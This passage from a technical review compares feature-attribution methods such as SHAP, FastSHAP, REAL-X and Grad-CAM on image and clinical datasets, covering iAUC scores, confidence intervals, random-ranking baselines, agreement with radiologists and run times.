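| Grad-CAM | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
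| CXPlain | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Higher inclusion scores and lower exclusion scores are better. The 95% confidence intervals extend 0.01 to 0.02 on either side. DeepSHAP is a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, and CXPlain trains a second network to output attributions that aren't Shapley values.

SHAP-S scores best on inclusion and FastSHAP scores best on exclusion. Jethani and colleagues call FastSHAP the most versatile method because it is the only one that does well on both. They find SHAP-S's lead on CIFAR-10 surprising because its heatmaps look noisy, while FastSHAP's highlight the objects in the pictures.

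FastSHAP clearly leads on exclusion on CIFAR-10, but on Imagenette it beats Grad-CAM by only 0.01. The researchers repeated the test with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the predicted class. Grad-CAM then had the best (lowest) exclusion score on Imagenette, 7.77 to FastSHAP's 7.98, although the intervals overlap.

### Clinical data

The 2023 comparison uses the log-likelihood iAUC. Jethani and colleagues ran the seven class-dependent methods on the predicted class to avoid label leakage. The ECG model is a 34-layer convolutional network that takes one of the twelve leads as input, and the test set has 2,163 ECGs. The retinal model is a convolutional network pretrained on ordinary photographs. The discharge-note model is a version of BERT, a small language model, pretrained on clinical text.

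| Method | ECGs | Retinal photographs | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | **−0.068** | −1.879 | – |
| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | – |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | **−1.400** | −0.634 |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | **−0.614** |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | **−0.614** |
| SHAP | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
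| SmoothGrad | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend 0.004 to 0.013 from the score for ECGs, 0.014 to 0.033 for retinal photographs and 0.003 to 0.007 for notes. REAL-X has no score for notes because it failed to train on them with any of five settings.

The ranking of methods changes substantially from one dataset to another. REAL-X and Grad-CAM have the two best scores on ECGs and the two worst on retinal photographs. Integrated Gradients is second on retinal photographs, second to last on ECGs and last on notes. The rank correlation between the ECG and retinal scores is about −0.4. With only ten methods, a correlation of that size is compatible with no relationship, but it gives no reason to expect the best method on one dataset to be the best on another.

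REAL-X's fall may be due to its training. It learns to pick one small set of features, and its score for a feature is the probability of picking it. It isn't trained to order the features it would leave out, but most of the inclusion curve depends on that order. This would matter little for an ECG if a few segments contain most of the evidence. Jethani and colleagues' more general explanation is that methods that train a second network sometimes optimize poorly or overfit.

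### Do the differences mean anything?

On ECGs, REAL-X, Grad-CAM, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL clearly score better than the other six methods, but the intervals of these four all overlap, so the table doesn't show which of them is best. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad clearly score worst.

On the notes, the eight methods' scores differ by at most 0.021. The best methods improve on a blank note's score of −0.693 by 0.079, and the worst improves on it by 0.058. Their scores correspond to typical probabilities of 0.54 and 0.53 for the true label. The four methods that query a model on many versions of each note (LIME, SHAP, SHAP-S and SHAP-KL) score slightly higher than the rest. This difference is probably real, but probably too small for a clinician to notice.

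All methods are scored on the same patients, and a hard patient lowers every method's score, so an interval for the difference between two methods would usually be narrower than one inferred from their separate intervals. Jethani and colleagues don't report such differences. However, the intervals for the notes may be too narrow. The paper lists 584 test notes, but its run-time table lists 3,063 text samples, which are probably the 128-token segments of those notes. Segments from one note share a label and a patient, so treating them as independent would exaggerate the precision.

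The averages that Jethani and colleagues use to compare types of method are also sensitive to which methods are in each group. On the notes, distribution-aware methods average −0.626 and the others average −0.623. Comparing matched pairs is more informative. SHAP-KL and SHAP-S differ mainly in whether they score features by KL divergence or by the probability of one class, as do FastSHAP-KL and FastSHAP. The KL version scores better in both pairs on ECGs and retinal photographs, but worse in both on notes, by 0.004 and 0.007. For SHAP-KL and SHAP-S, only the ECG difference is larger than the intervals.

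In a further test on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and SHAP-S scored −1.461, which correspond to typical probabilities of 0.36 and 0.23. The gap is large, but the paper gives no intervals for it. SHAP-S had the best inclusion score on CIFAR-10 in the FastSHAP experiments, but those experiments measured accuracy and didn't include SHAP-KL.

### Worse than guessing?

Ignoring the photograph and giving each of the five retinal grades a probability of 20% would score ln 0.2, or −1.609. Taken at face value, most of these rankings are no better than that. Only FastSHAP-KL and Integrated Gradients score clearly above it. Grad-CAM, REAL-X, FastSHAP and SmoothGrad score clearly below it, and the other four are too close to call.

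The evaluator is the more likely cause of the low scores. Jethani and colleagues trained the surrogate on the same training set as the original model, and they describe balancing the grades only in the images used to validate and test explanations. The surrogate therefore probably learned the original mix of mostly normal eyes and predicted "normal" whenever it had little evidence. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't discuss the low scores.

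Suppose the visible squares of a photograph are five times as common in the most severe grade as in any other. With equal numbers of each grade, the correct probability of the most severe grade is 5/9, or 0.56. A surrogate that has learned the original frequencies starts from 2% instead of 20% and arrives at 0.09. The log-likelihood is then −2.38, below the −1.61 of a uniform guess, even though the ranking put informative squares first and the surrogate used them correctly.

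By this reasoning, the right baseline is a blank photograph, which would score about −2.49 under the original frequencies. All ten methods beat that by at least 0.5. But we still can't tell from the scores which method is best on a balanced test set, because the mismatch doesn't affect all methods equally. It lowers a method's score most when the surrogate's prediction for a diseased eye is uncertain given the features the method selects.

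To correct the mismatch, one could divide each grade's predicted probability by its frequency in the training data and rescale the results to add up to 1. In the example, this turns 0.09 back into 0.56. The correction needs no retraining, but it works only if the surrogate's probabilities were accurate for the original mix of grades. The paper reports no such correction.

### Comparison with a random ranking

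Neither the FastSHAP paper nor the 2023 paper includes a random ranking, so it's unclear how much the rankings contribute to the scores. This matters most where the methods have similar scores. On both ECGs and notes, the lowest-scoring method gains about 70% as much over a blank input as the best one does, and a random ranking would gain something too.

Hill and colleagues included random rankings when they tested OrdShap in 2025. Four of their five tasks use records from two intensive-care databases, eICU and MIMIC-III, to predict death or a stay of at least three days. The fifth uses film reviews, with sentences as features.

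| Task | Random, inclusion | Lowest real method | OrdShap | Random, exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, length of stay | 0.812 | 0.866 (LIME) | 0.913 | 0.821 |
| eICU, death | 0.769 | 0.776 (LIME) | 0.809 | 0.759 |
| MIMIC-III, length of stay | 0.851 | 0.885 (LIME) | 0.899 | 0.866 |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.705 | 0.804 (LIME) | 0.862 | 0.694 |
| Film reviews | 0.797 | 0.784 (DeepLIFT) | 0.866 | 0.849 |

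Random feature rankings get most of the area under the inclusion curve, so a high iAUC doesn't by itself show that a method is good. A score of 0.885, for example, is only 0.034 above the 0.851 that a random order gets. For predicting death in eICU, LIME scores only 0.007 above random, and each of the two scores has a standard error of about 0.016.

On film reviews, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients do slightly worse than random on both the inclusion and exclusion tests, whether the tests measure accuracy or the model's output. The gaps are small, so it is safer to say that these methods do no better than random. Hill and colleagues averaged the methods' token scores to score each sentence, which may have let the scores of positive and negative words cancel out.

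Random rankings also allow a rough check on the FastSHAP results. The inclusion and exclusion curves for a random ranking should have the same area under them, because both tests run the evaluator on random subsets of features, and each subset size appears equally often over the whole curve. In the four hospital tasks, the two areas differ by at most 0.015. The difference is 0.052 for film reviews, perhaps because a review has few sentences, so rounding matters more.

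SmoothGrad's two areas in the FastSHAP experiments are nearly equal (0.72 and 0.70 on CIFAR-10, 0.73 and 0.72 on Imagenette), as one would expect if its ranking of image patches were close to random. This doesn't prove that it is, since a ranking could be good at one end and bad at the other, but it is a reason to compare SmoothGrad with a random ranking. In the log-odds results, all eight methods have larger exclusion areas than inclusion areas, as if every ranking were worse than random. The accuracy results suggest the opposite, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

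*AGOP-IxG* (2026) also found small differences between methods on tabular data. It compared five methods by the area under ROAR curves, which are made by removing the top-ranked features and retraining the model. Over four training runs, the areas ranged from 0.3940 to 0.4005 on one dataset and from 0.3743 to 0.3834 on the other, and neighbouring methods' intervals overlapped. The paper concludes that all five methods find comparably important features. But it notes that a retrained model can use correlated features in place of the removed ones, so the test may just be poor at distinguishing rankings.

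### Do radiologists agree?

The chest X-ray experiment in the 2021 EVAL-X paper allows a comparison between an automatic score and expert opinion. Jethani and colleagues asked the two radiologists to rank the four methods by whether their selections gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. The selections appeared in random order, and ties were possible. EVAL-X scored the same methods on 300 test images:

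| Method | Radiologists' average rank (1 is best) | EVAL-X accuracy | EVAL-X AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 1.08 | 70.3% | 0.777 |
| BASE-X | 2.29 | 51.7% | 0.595 |
| INVASE | 2.85 | 52.3% | 0.548 |
| L2X | 3.57 | 54.0% | 0.581 |

REAL-X ranks first both on EVAL-X and in the radiologists' opinion. Its high EVAL-X score was partly to be expected, because REAL-X and EVAL-X both train a predictor on random masks in the same way. The radiologists' opinion has no such connection to REAL-X, so the agreement is useful support for EVAL-X.

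The rankings match only in first place. EVAL-X accuracy puts the other three methods in the opposite order to the radiologists, and AUROC gives yet another order. The automatic order is probably noise, because with 300 images an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Guessing would also get about half of these images right, so by EVAL-X accuracy all three methods selected almost nothing useful. The radiologists saw clear differences between them, perhaps because they gave credit for a selection in a plausible place even when it didn't help with the prediction.

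The study tests one selection per image, scored by accuracy and AUROC. It supports training an evaluator on random masks, but it doesn't test a full ranking of the features or the log-likelihood that iAUC uses.

### Run times

Differences in speed are much larger than differences in score. This table converts the total run times in the 2023 paper to seconds per input:

| Method | ECG | Retinal photograph | Text segment | Training in hours (ECGs, retinal, text) |
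|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.6 | 0.7 | – | None |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.4 | 94 | 14 | None |
| SmoothGrad | 1.8 | 58 | 8 | None |
| LIME | 3.8 | 160 | 26 | None |
| SHAP | 4.0 | 153 | 26 | None |
| SHAP-S | 4.2 | 166 | 27 | 0.3, 22, 0.6 |
| SHAP-KL | 4.0 | 152 | 27 | 0.3, 22, 0.6 |
| FastSHAP | Under 0.02 | Under 0.02 | Under 0.02 | 0.9, 60, 34 |
| FastSHAP-KL | Under 0.02 | Under 0.02 | Under 0.02 | 1.3, 49, 55 |
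| REAL-X | Under 0.02 | Under 0.02 | – | 1.5, 60, – |

Training FastSHAP-KL saves time only when there are many inputs to explain. It takes less total time than SHAP-KL after at most about 1,150 ECGs or retinal photographs, but on text this can take up to about 7,500 segments. It also scores slightly lower than SHAP-KL on text. FastSHAP may still be an option when training data is scarce, because on Imagenette it beat most other methods on both inclusion and exclusion with a quarter of the training images.

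These times depend heavily on settings. Integrated Gradients took 94 seconds per retinal photograph, but about 0.05 seconds per image in the FastSHAP experiments. For the retinal photographs, the 2023 researchers tried up to 1,024 gradient steps per input and kept the number that scored best, while the FastSHAP experiments used a software package's default. The retinal photographs also have about six times as many pixels, and the hardware was different.

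The faster of OrdShap's two versions scored 0.001 to 0.009 higher than SHAP on inclusion area but took 26 to 42 times as long. OrdShap also measures the effect of each feature's position, which SHAP doesn't, so the extra time may be worthwhile for someone who needs that.

### Choosing a method

Jethani and colleagues recommend distribution-aware methods if the attribution method has access to the true label. For the predicted label, they say it isn't clear which type of method is preferable, and they advise reading the inclusion curve at the percentage of features that people will see. In their example, the top 10% of features might account for 90% of the model's accuracy, and a user who finds that insufficient would try another method.

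This is better advice than picking the winner from a table, because the winners change with the data and an area gives little information about a particular explanation size. A hospital that wants to highlight 13 tokens in each 128-token segment needs the height of the curve at n = 10. The 2023 paper tabulates only areas for predicted labels, so even a hospital with very similar notes would have to draw its own curves.

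It should also draw one for a random ranking. This takes little compute: scoring a random order on the 13-point grid takes 13 runs of the evaluator per input, while SHAP needs at least 512 model runs per input at the settings in the 2023 paper. If a method barely beats random at the chosen size, its highlights aren't worth showing, even if its area looks good.

A method and its settings should be chosen on different data from the final test. Jethani and colleagues tuned settings such as the number of feature subsets on a separate validation set. Choosing among ten methods also requires separate data, because the best of ten noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance.

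When two methods still have similar scores, it makes sense to choose the one that needs fewer resources. For the ECG model, that would be Grad-CAM, which is within 0.001 of the top score and needs no extra training. For the notes, it would be LIME or SHAP, which match SHAP-S without needing a surrogate to compute the attributions. Newer methods such as Ra-NEM, which Møller and colleagues trained directly for insertion area, are also worth considering, but their published scores come from other tests and can't be compared with those in the iAUC table.
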